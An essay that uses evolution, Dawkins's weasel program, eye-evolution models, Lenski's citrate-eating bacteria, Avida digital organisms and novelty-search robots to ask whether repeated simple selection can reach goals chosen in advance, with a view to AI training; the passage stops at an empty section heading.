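# Can simple selection rules, repeated many times, achieve complex designed goals? Evolution as evidence and as a model for AI

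## The claim, and how repeated selection works

Repeated selection changes things in small steps. Something produces copies with slight differences, a test determines which copies survive, and the next round starts from the survivors. Natural evolution, animal breeding and many computer programs that search for good designs all work this way. The test, or selection rule, can be very simple. In nature, it is which organisms leave more offspring, and over billions of years this produced eyes, wings and the human brain.

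Some people draw a general claim about design from this record. The strong form is that a simple rule, applied often enough, can reach any goal a designer sets. The weak form is that such a rule can reach many complex outcomes, whether or not anyone can choose them in advance. The difference matters in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers improve systems through enormous numbers of small, scored changes and care a great deal about which outcome they get.

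There are two objections to using evolution as evidence for the strong claim. The first is that evolution had no target, so the existence of eyes is poor evidence that selection can produce something specified in advance. The second is that evolution was extremely slow.

Both objections turn up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* states the no-target objection in its title. On slowness, Yudkowsky (2007) calculates in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that a gene that gives its bearers 3% more children needs, on average, 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, if it spreads at all. (The formula is 2 ln(N)/s, with N the population and s the advantage.) At 25 years to a human generation, that is about 19,000 years for one improvement.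 Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training more broadly, arguing that animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes and nearly all of it is lost when their generation dies.

The objection that evolution has no target doesn't refute the weak claim, since an eye is a complex outcome whether or not anyone wanted it. Evolution's slowness is a problem for both forms of the claim, unless something other than nature can run the process faster.

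### Variation, selection and inheritance

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring resemble their parents in these rates. The population will evolve as long as all three hold.

Repeated selection can't produce anything new without a source of variation. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates this with beads falling through a stack of ever finer meshes. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom, and all of them were already in the pile at the top. Inheritance is also necessary because it lets improvements accumulate. If copying scrambles a variant so badly that the next round keeps nothing of it, each round is a fresh guess, and a thousand rounds do no better than a thousand separate guesses.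 A population is optional. Arthur shows that a single string of letters, altered repeatedly, is enough, provided that it rarely loses the letters that are already right.

Biologists and computer scientists often picture the process as a walk over a fitness landscape. In biology, fitness means expected reproductive success; in computing, it is the score the selection rule gives a variant. Variants that differ by one small change are neighbours on the landscape, and height represents fitness, so good variants form hills. A local rule compares the current variant only with its neighbours, so the walk goes up the nearest hill. It may then stop at a local optimum, a variant that no single small change improves, although better ones exist farther away.

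*The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing, 2016) mentions the binary coding of numbers as a trap for evolutionary programs. Suppose the goal is the number 8, the score is closeness to 8, and a small change flips one binary digit. The number 7 is only one away from 8, but 7 is 0111 in binary and 8 is 1000, so they differ in every digit. Flipping one digit of 0111 gives 15, 3, 5 or 6, which are all further from 8 than 7 is, so the rule stays at 7. If a small change added or subtracted one instead, the rule would reach 8 in a single step. Whether a local optimum exists therefore depends on what counts as a small change as well as on the goal.

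This small example refutes the strong claim, read literally, because a strictly local rule may never reach its goal, however many times it is repeated. Allowing occasional jumps to any variant makes the claim true, since the rule will then reach every goal eventually, but so will blind guessing. The claim is interesting only with a limit on the number of trials.

To stay within such a limit, a local rule needs intermediate variants that it favours and that lead on to the goal. The evolution of the eye had such intermediates, because even a crude eye that forms no clear image can reveal the direction of a moving predator.

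### Turing's experimenter

The idea of having a person do the selecting instead of nature is as old as the discussion of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation. He estimated that writing the program by hand would take about sixty people fifty years. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind, and then to educate it.

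No one would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," he wrote, and he expected an intelligent experimenter to speed it up. Just as important, the experimenter need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help.

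In outline, Turing's proposal answers both objections, because it gives the process a target and a faster way to judge results. But it was a forecast with little evidence behind it. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, by a method he thought too unorthodox to count as a success.

The substitution also introduces a problem that natural evolution does not have. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, but a teacher can be satisfied with a pupil who has not been taught well. The teacher's satisfaction is a proxy, meaning a quantity that one can measure and select for in place of the designed goal, which is the outcome someone wants and chose at the start. When a person does the selecting, the process can succeed on the proxy without achieving the goal. In natural evolution, reproductive success is not a proxy for anything else.

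### The weasel program

The best-known demonstration of repeated selection with a target is a small program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows 27^28 phrases of that length, or about 1.2 × 10^40. Typing at random would take about that many attempts, on average, to produce the line.

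Dawkins's program started from a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target phrase, and bred the next generation from it. In the three runs he reported, the program produced the phrase after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

An even simpler version allows an exact calculation. Change one random character at a time, and keep the result if it is no worse than before. Suppose that k characters are still wrong. The next trial improves the phrase only if it lands on one of those k positions (a chance of k in 28) and also draws the right symbol (1 in 27). On average, then, the next improvement takes 28 × 27 / k trials. Adding up these waits from an all-wrong start, where k is 28, down to the last wrong character gives

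28 × 27 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/28) ≈ 2,969 trials.

Doerr and colleagues prove the general formula for a version in which the new symbol always differs from the old one. That version uses 26 instead of 27, which gives a total of about 2,859.

Progress slows as the phrase nears the target. The first correct character takes 27 trials on average and the last takes 756, about a quarter of the total. A target twice as long, 56 characters, would need about 7,000 trials by the local rule, while the number of possible phrases would grow to about 10^80. Adding more trials does little to help blind guessing. Arthur calculates that a billion random trials can be expected to find a target of about six letters, and that a billion searchers making a billion trials each would find one of about twelve.

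*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) uses the same arithmetic to answer the argument that evolution had too little time. In its model, each of 20,000 genes has a 1 in 40 chance per round of getting a favourable mutation, and the population keeps every improvement while the search continues at the other genes. All 20,000 improvements arrive in about 390 rounds, whereas getting them all at once would take more than 10^32,000 rounds. The comparison is a sound reply to people who treat evolution as blind guessing, but it underestimates evolutionary time because it counts an improvement as soon as it appears, before it has spread. On Yudkowsky's figures, a single gene with a 3% advantage would need more than 390 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, although many genes can spread at the same time.

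### What the example takes for granted

The weasel program is given its target sentence in advance, and in 1998 two creationist writers, Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland, objected that an intelligent programmer had chosen it. TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1*, an entry in an archive of replies to creationist arguments, responds that Dawkins meant the program to show the difference between cumulative and single-step selection, and never offered it as a model of evolution as a whole. That is fair to Dawkins, who himself warned that life has no distant target.

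The strong claim is about goals that people set, so a target is acceptable. The problem is that the programmer already knows the solution letter by letter and doesn't really need to search for it. Someone who wants a better engine or a new drug knows what it should do, but has no list of its parts to compare each attempt with.

The scoring also helps the search, because every correct letter earns credit whatever the other 27 are. Fixing any wrong letter therefore raises the score, and the search can't get stuck on a partly correct phrase. If the program gave credit only for the complete phrase, the goal would be the same, but all the wrong strings would tie. The rule would wander among them, and the search would take about as long as blind guessing. This example shows that a precise goal is not enough, because partial success also has to raise the score. Computer scientists have proved theorems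 about which targets a local rule can reach in a practical number of trials.

Each intermediate stage may also have to work on its own. Arthur illustrates this with a word game in which HEAD must become TAIL one letter at a time. If any string is allowed, four changes are enough. If every stage has to be an English word, a possible route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, which takes five. Changing TEAL to TELL brings the word no closer to TAIL, but the two changes that would, to TAAL or TEIL, don't produce everyday words. A rule that accepted only improvements would therefore stop at TEAL, while one that also accepted ties could reach TAIL. Some targets may have no route made up of working stages.

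The number of trials needed also depends on how much feedback each one gives. Turing observed that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of them. In the one-character version of the weasel program, each trial yields a single yes or no. Identifying one phrase among 1.2 × 10^40 takes at least 133 such answers on average, and the local rule uses nearly 3,000, about twenty times the minimum. Wilf and Ewens assume richer feedback, in which the guesser learns after each round which letters are right and guesses again only at the others. The weasel phrase would then take about 104 rounds.

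Dawkins found it hard to aim for a particular result with another program he wrote, which drew branching figures from nine numerical "genes". He chose one figure by eye from each litter, and the program bred the next litter from it. In 29 generations, one line went from a single dot to something very like an insect, which astonished him because he had hoped for trees. He had not recorded the insect's genes, so he tried to breed it again. Resemblance to an insect is a much vaguer guide than a count of correct letters, and although he knew the starting point and had pictures of every stage, he followed several false trails before he found the insect or something close to it.

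### Three questions for each case

These examples suggest what to ask of any process that relies on repeated selection, whether in nature, on a farm or in a computer.

Arthur calls an outcome complex if random search would take an extremely long time to find it. This definition suits selection better than one based on the number of different parts. A specific string of 23 gibberish letters is as complex as a 23-letter line of Shakespeare, because each is equally hard to hit by chance. Reaching either is a much smaller achievement if 22 of the letters are already in place at the start.

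We can ask whether selection produced what the selector wanted only if someone chose the goal before the process began, and no one did so for natural evolution. When someone did choose a goal, a high score doesn't prove that the result meets it, because the score may be a proxy. The weasel program avoids this problem because its score directly counts the characters that match the target phrase.

The number of trials is the number of variants tested, which can be much larger than the number of generations. Dawkins's 43 generations would mean 4,300 trials if each litter held a hundred copies, but he did not report the litter size. Trials also differ greatly in how long they take. A single trial with animals can take a lifetime, while Dawkins's entire first weasel run took about half an hour, and the program needed only 11 seconds after he rewrote it in a faster programming language.

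## The eye and the citrate-eating bacteria: natural evolution without a target

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin admitted that it seemed absurd to suppose natural selection had formed the eye, which adjusts its focus and controls how much light it lets in. He argued that this difficulty, "though insuperable by our imagination", does not refute his theory if eyes range from very simple to complex, each grade is useful to its owner, and offspring inherit the variations. Darwin could point to living animals with eyes of many grades, but he could not say how many small steps separate the simplest from the most complex.

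### A calculated route to the eye

*A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (Nilsson and Pelger, 1994) starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent protective layer above it and a layer of dark pigment below. The patch registers light and dark but forms no image. Nilsson and Pelger used optics to calculate how much spatial detail an eye of a given shape could detect. They then changed the eye in steps of 1%, altering a length, a width or the density of protein in the tissue, and required the changes to increase the detail it could detect.

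The patch first sinks into a cup, whose walls block light from different directions for different cells. Once the cup is deep, narrowing its opening sharpens the image more than deepening it further, and the eye comes to resemble a pinhole camera. But a small hole lets in little light, so later improvements come from the transparent tissue that fills the cup. Tissue with denser protein bends light more strongly, and the denser region gradually becomes a lens that focuses an image on the receptor cells, producing an eye much like a fish's.

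The whole route takes 1,829 steps. To convert steps into generations, Nilsson and Pelger assumed that half of the variation in a trait is heritable, that individuals typically differ from the average by 1%, and that selection is very weak (an intensity of 0.01, on the scale that breeders use). Multiplying the three gives the change per generation:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

At that rate, a 1% step takes about 199 generations, and all 1,829 steps take just under 364,000 generations, or the same number of years for a small sea animal that breeds once a year. Even if evolution were a hundred times slower, the route would take such an animal about 36 million years, far less than the more than 500 million years that animals have had eyes.

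*The Evolution of Complex Organs*, a review that reproduces the sequence of stages, notes that this work is a theoretical model, though people often call it a simulation. The model has no population and no random mutations, so a useful change always appears. It assumes that selection constantly favours sharper vision, starts with the receptor cells already in place, and leaves out the nerves and brain that an animal needs to use an image. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for varying the assumptions. Its preliminary analyses support the original estimate, with the caveat that the model may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry.

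Nilsson and Pelger therefore answered Darwin's question about the route by showing that small changes can keep improving vision along a path that is short by geological standards. Their calculation can't show how likely a given lineage is to take that path.

### Simulated animals that grow eyes

Nilsson also co-authored *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), which presents a much fuller model that includes random variation and a brain. The researchers put simulated animals into a virtual world, each descended from an animal with one eye and one light receptor. Mutations could add eyes and receptors or move the eyes around the body. Each new animal then learned a task from scratch, and its score influenced which designs the next generation built on. With 16 animals per generation, the researchers tested roughly 3,200 of about 10^20 possible designs.

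Different tasks produced different eyes. Animals that had to get through a maze quickly evolved seven small eyes spread around the body, each with four receptors. Those that had to tell food from similar-looking poison evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each.

In a further experiment on lenses, only the pupil could change at first. It shrank almost to a pinhole, and performance then levelled off because the image was too dark. From generation 30 onward, mutations could also shape a light-bending element in the eye. Performance dipped while the shapes were random, but after generation 50 well-defined lenses appeared, and the pupils stayed fairly large. The team ran the search five times from different random starting points to check that the outcome wasn't due to chance.

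MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* quotes an outside biologist, Lauren Sumner-Rooney, who welcomes the way the animals learn to use their eyes, since older models treated vision in isolation. Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* reports that the animals received no instructions. That is right about the form of the eyes but misleading about their function, because Tiwary and colleagues rewarded animals for reaching food and penalised them for touching poison. They write that they "code the desired function through fitness". They also made lenses possible by including a light-bending element among the traits that could mutate. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which models the evolution of colour vision under a set task, presents its method as a way to test hypotheses, not a literal replay of history.

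### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Bacteria breed fast enough for researchers to watch natural selection in living things. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, identical except for a genetic marker. Every day researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. Growing back a hundredfold takes between six and seven doublings, so a year of daily transfers amounts to about 2,400 generations. Cells that leave more descendants by the next transfer make up more of the 1%, without anyone choosing them. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to rerun evolution from that point.

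One motive for the experiment was to learn whether populations in identical environments would evolve along similar paths (Lenski, 2017), and for the most part they did. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* puts the typical gain in fitness at about 70% over 50,000 generations, while any two populations usually differed by only a few per cent. The cells also grew larger, and they now start multiplying soon after a transfer. The ancestor took about an hour, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

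The exception concerns citrate, which is in the liquid by historical accident. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the recipe to 1950, when citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria in a laboratory procedure. Later laboratories never took it out. The liquid contains about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present.

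In 2003, at around 31,500 generations, cells that could use citrate, though poorly, appeared in one of the twelve populations. Soon after 33,000 generations, much better citrate users took over most of the flask, and the population grew several-fold, which made the liquid visibly cloudier.

The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive in the presence of oxygen. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen. Because the protein exports another nutrient, succinate, in exchange for citrate, the cells gained little until a further mutation let them take succinate back in. These changes were far smaller than the evolution of an eye and required no gene with a new function, but they still took one population about 15 years and, by one estimate, some 100 trillion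 cells.

Barrick (2025), in *LTEE Updates*, reports that the team froze the samples for generation 82,500 in November 2025. Eleven of the twelve populations still don't eat citrate, which shows how unusual it was for one to evolve that ability.

### Rerunning evolution from the frozen samples

There are two obvious explanations for why only one population evolved the ability to eat citrate, and why it took so long. The final mutation might be extremely rare, so that any population could have had it at any time, with luck. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the mutation were simply rare, early and late samples should be equally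 likely to evolve the ability.

Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely. Blount concluded that one or more earlier mutations had made the final one more likely.

*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* later described a candidate, a mutation in an enzyme of central metabolism. Every citrate-using strain had the mutation, as did earlier members of the same branch that could not yet use citrate. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, the population had adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of other cells, which made access to citrate slightly useful when it had previously been harmful.

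Leon and colleagues put an active copy of the citrate transporter into the ancestor and 23 later strains, then compared each one's fitness with that of an otherwise identical strain without it. In the ancestor, the added copy seemed to give an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest effect such a test can detect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. In the strain where it finally succeeded, the advantage was about 2%.

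So the first step toward using citrate was probably available at the start. But other mutations gave a larger improvement in growth on glucose, and cells with those mutations would have driven the weak citrate users extinct before they could acquire the second mutation. Some of the winning mutations then made the first step harmful. It became worthwhile again only after still more mutations, and by then growth on glucose was improving slowly enough for cells with a slight advantage to survive. For thousands of generations, selection for immediate gains kept this population from reaching a stepping stone, one of the intermediate variants that a local rule needs.

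### How much depended on the daily routine?

A second group of microbiologists thinks the role of history in all this is overstated. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew bacteria with citrate as the only food, or with a small supplement of glucose or glycerol, and left them for a week or more at a time. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations and the refinements came within 100. (Starving bacteria rarely divide, so most of the mutants took between 19 and 77 days to appear.)

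Several of the citrate users came from Lenski's own ancestral strain, and one of these arose in a medium equivalent to his. The important difference was that the cultures were transferred weekly instead of daily. The glucose runs out on the first day, so a citrate user in a weekly culture has the rest of the week to multiply while its neighbours starve, compared with a few hours under daily transfer.

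Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, conclude that the citrate mutation does not depend on history at all. They attribute much of the delay to Lenski's choice of strain, which has a defect in its succinate uptake system, and predict that with another common laboratory strain, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have quickly evolved the ability to use citrate. They also estimate the chance of both necessary mutations at about 1 in 10^14, which is roughly the number of cells the population had gone through.

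Their experiments show that the ancestor could reach citrate use without 30,000 generations of preparation. But the estimate does not explain Blount's main result, because a rare accident would be just as rare in the late samples as in the early ones. The two sets of findings are compatible if the selection regime determines how much the outcome depends on history. Citrate use depended on which other mutations were present when the reward for it was weak, but evolved almost routinely when the reward was strong.

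In *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) grew citrate-using bacteria on citrate alone for 2,500 generations. The bacteria adapted rapidly, but many cells died, and their metabolism remained poorly matched to their new food.

### Why eyes recur

Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergence. Camera eyes, with one lens and one retina, arose separately in vertebrates and in the ancestors of squid and octopuses. Their separate origins show in the nerve fibres, which run in front of the receptors in vertebrates, leaving a blind spot where they exit, but behind the receptors in octopuses. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) collects many other cases, including the rotary motors that drive swimming filaments, which evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled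 organisms. Such cases make evolution look reliable to some people, and National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes the view that a rerun of life's history would come out much the same, apart from details.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued the opposite, that replaying the tape of life would produce a different living world each time. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) uses the term "historical contingency" for this dependence of outcomes on earlier chance events, such as the order in which mutations appear.

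Evolution is contingent partly because the value of a mutation can depend on which others are already present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* argues that if every mutation had a fixed value, later steps would not depend on earlier ones in this way. The weasel program has no such dependence because it scores each letter separately. The dependence is strong for the citrate transporter, where the same change helped some strains and badly harmed others.

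The evolution of eyes seems closer to the weasel program. A slightly deeper eye cup or narrower opening helps almost any animal that moves in the light, whatever the rest of its body is like, and optics allows only a few good ways to form an image. That would explain why so many lineages evolved similar eyes.

Still, the eye record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. The lineages inherited light-sensitive proteins from common ancestors, so each started with part of what an eye needs. The record also lists successes without counting failures. Tiwary and colleagues mention ragworms, snails, flatworms and jellyfish as animals that have kept simple vision without recognising objects. The evidence from the flasks includes every failure, but it comes from only twelve populations of one strain in one medium.

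Repeatable outcomes and dependence on history can occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, a 2024 study of starving bacteria, reports that populations often acquired the same mutations and that the benefit of many mutations depended on earlier ones. Lenski's populations gained similar amounts of fitness, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

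### Complex outcomes and chosen outcomes

Neither the eye nor citrate use was a goal. Lenski's routine selects bacteria that leave more descendants by the next transfer, however they do it. Animals with better sight left more descendants where sight was useful. Selection does not tend to preserve sight where it isn't useful, and fish that settled in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes.

A trait can even spread without being useful. Six of Lenski's populations began with a mutation that lets them digest the sugar arabinose. The flasks contain no arabinose, so the mutation serves only as a marker. In one of the six, an exact reversal of this mutation took over during 2024, according to a report by the lab manager Alexa Morton in Barrick's updates. At 80,000 generations about one colony in a hundred had lost the ability to digest arabinose, and at 80,767 all 54 on the plate had. The reversal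 brings no benefit in the flask, so it presumably spread because the same cells carried another mutation that was beneficial. Someone who saw only the result might mistake the reversal for a target of selection.

This is why the eye is such weak evidence for the strong claim. People pick it as an example after it has evolved, because it is impressive. A process that always ended in one of a million equally complex and equally likely outcomes would produce an impressive example every time, but it would hit an outcome named in advance about once in a million attempts.

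Lenski's experiment gives a real comparison. Had he announced in 1988 that the goal was faster growth in the flask, all twelve populations would have met it. Had he announced citrate use, eleven would still be failing. The daily transfer rewards growth directly and rewards citrate use only when a cell can already do it well enough to outgrow its competitors. (One can reply that evolution did have a target, namely reproduction, but whether humans then count as a hit or a miss is disputed.)

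Convergence partly repairs the argument. Camera eyes evolved more than once, so a biologist could reasonably bet that animals hunting in bright water on another planet would evolve them too. But the biologist would be betting on something we already know selection can produce. A designer's goals depend on what people want, whether or not selection has ever produced it.

A designer can also change the rule, as Van Hofwegen and colleagues did when they made citrate the main food and got their mutants in weeks. Their idea came from a 1982 experiment in which the microbiologist Barry Hall wanted *E. coli* that could live on a compound called phenyl-arabinose. He supplied it as the intended food, and after 14 days the bacteria were multiplying, but they were eating the citrate in the medium.

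## Simulated organisms and robots: selection for a task that people chose

Hall's bacteria could eat citrate because he had overlooked an ingredient in the flask. Researchers who run evolution on a computer write the whole environment themselves, and they can choose a goal before the first round and record every variant. They did this for decades before anyone used language models to write programs. Their experiments test the strong claim more directly than any natural case because people chose the outcome in advance.

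### Programs that copy themselves

Some of the best evidence comes from Avida, a system in which small computer programs evolve. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) traces its ancestry to the computer viruses of the 1980s, which copied themselves but did not evolve. The ecologist Thomas Ray then built Tierra, in which self-copying programs mutated and competed. Tierra rewarded only fast copying, so the programs became shorter, and some lost their own copying instructions and ran their neighbours' instead. Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, also lets experimenters reward calculations they choose. A program that performs one of these calculations receives extra processing time, so it runs faster and copies itself sooner.

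An Avida program is a loop of instructions, each drawn from a set of 26. Some of these instructions copy the loop into a new program, one instruction at a time, and the system introduces random errors. At the usual settings, a program of 50 instructions makes a faulty copy about one time in five. Each copy replaces a nearby program on a crowded grid. The faster copiers spread without anyone ranking the programs, as they do in Lenski's flasks, but in Avida the experimenter decides what makes a program fast.

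### One goal, two reward schemes

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) chose a function called EQU, short for "equals". A program receives two strings of 32 binary digits and must output a third, with a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. All 32 digits have to be right. The only logical operation among the 26 available instructions is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions that fetch and store the intermediate results, and the shortest version the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

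Each population began as 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself and do nothing else. Of its 50 instructions, 35 were blanks. The researchers rewarded programs with faster processing for performing EQU or any of eight simpler functions. The two simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the reward doubled with each extra NAND a function needed, so EQU multiplied speed by 32. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU.

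In another 50 populations the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none of them evolved it. They did not lack trials. Their programs stayed small and copied quickly, so they tested an average of 21.5 million variants each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with the full set of rewards. Either number is negligible beside the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions. The goal and the prize for reaching it were the same in both groups, but the second group faced the equivalent of a weasel program that gives credit only for the complete phrase. (For some targets, as a later proof shows, there is no partial credit to give.)

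The researchers did not have to know which simpler functions mattered. They withdrew the reward from one or two of the eight at a time, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations under each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once under every combination. The researchers needed to reward enough intermediate functions to leave some route to EQU open, which is much easier than planning the route themselves.

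### Steps backwards

The computer recorded every ancestor, so Lenski and colleagues could follow one successful lineage from the first program to EQU. The lineage took 111 steps, counting only births at which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have spread along with useful mutations that followed.

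The mutation at step 110 stopped the program from performing NAND, a rewarded function, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting combination of instructions, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, that program lost the ability. Its ability to perform EQU therefore depended on a mutation that selection had acted against when it appeared.

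That first program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. These interdependent instructions arose gradually. Of the 35, 22 also served simpler functions, and nearly all the new ones were in place before the last mutation.

In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A rule that accepts only improvements and ties would have rejected those mutations. In Avida they can persist, because an inferior program can still live for a while and leave offspring.

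Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, thought the backward steps less surprising than they might seem. If a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s, it lasts for about 1/s generations. During that time a second mutation, which makes the pair beneficial, arises at rate μ₂. Such pairs therefore arise at a rate of about

μ₁ × μ₂ / s.

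In Avida, the chance that a copying error puts a particular wrong instruction in a particular place is about 1 in 10,000. If the first of two such errors halves fitness, the chance of getting both is about 2 in 100 million per birth. A run with 3,600 programs and 16,000 generations would therefore produce any given pair about once. Barton and Zuidema point out that most real organisms mutate far less often at any one place than Avida's programs do. A mutation rate a thousand times lower would make the pair a million times rarer.

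Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) later tested whether the harmful steps were useful. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, they blocked every harmful mutation in some populations and allowed them in others. The populations that were allowed harmful mutations ended up significantly fitter. The advantage shrank or vanished when the team substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate, so a designer can't count on harmful mutations to help the search in every case.

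### Who supplied the stepping stones?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function, EQU, that could be built from useful simpler ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their answer is fair as a defence of Darwin, since EQU never appeared without useful intermediates.

The result needs more careful interpretation as evidence for the strong claim, because the researchers knew that EQU could be built from NANDs and set the rewards for simpler functions accordingly. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes the biologist Francisco Ayala's objection that "Computers can give you only what you put in", which goes too far. The researchers supplied the rewards but not the programs that evolved, and the successful lineages took anywhere from 51 to 721 steps to reach EQU.

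The rewards were also very large. They multiply across functions, so a program that performs all nine gets 2^25, or about 34 million, times the processing speed. The gains in Lenski's flasks were far smaller. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011) reports that selection in Avida has no effect on mutations that change fitness by less than about 7.5%. Sanford is a well-known critic of evolutionary theory, but the size of the rewards is still a good reason not to infer natural rates of evolution from Avida. It matters less for design, where people can set the rewards as high as they like.

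Stepping stones can also come from competition. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave no extra reward for harder functions, but added parasites to half of their populations. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared a function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. Hosts that switched to a function the parasites lacked escaped infection. Parasites could still infect hosts that used older functions, so returning to a simple function offered little protection, and the hosts evolved harder ones. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. The researchers still chose the nine functions that hosts could use to feed, but they did not have to set higher rewards for the harder ones.

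### A maze in which getting closer doesn't help

The parasites favoured hosts that did something different, whether or not it was a step towards EQU. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) selected only for doing something different. Their simulated robots had to get through a maze in a fixed time. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the exit. A neural network, a web of simple connected units, turned the sensor readings into movements, and evolution altered this network.

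The obvious way to score a robot is by how close it is to the exit when time runs out. In a maze full of dead ends, selection on this score produced a successful robot in only 3 of 40 runs, even though each run could test 250,000 networks. Selection on random scores did about as well, succeeding in 4 of 40 runs.

Although the goal was clear, the score was a poor guide to progress because it measured straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls. Some dead ends lay close to the exit, while the real route first led away from it. A robot stuck in one of those dead ends outscored a robot that had covered the first part of the route, so selection discarded the better stepping stone.

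Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's alternative, ignores the exit when it decides which robots to copy. It compares a robot's final position, x, with the k nearest final positions of other robots, μ₁ to μₖ, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The score is the average distance:

novelty(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + ... + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.

Under novelty search, the first robot to stop at a dead end scores well, but the hundredth does not, because so many others have stopped there. Selection therefore favours robots that stop elsewhere, and a closed maze eventually runs out of unvisited places. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average. In an easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but selecting for closeness to the goal took three times as many trials.

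The result also held outside mazes, for a simulated two-legged robot. The obvious score for such a robot is the distance it travels, which can rank one that topples forward above one that has begun to swing its legs but falls sooner. Robots evolved under novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance.

Stanley had the idea while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. He was breeding an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car. Like Dawkins with his insect, he had not been aiming for it. Someone selecting for resemblance to a car would probably have rejected the face.

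### Where novelty search fails

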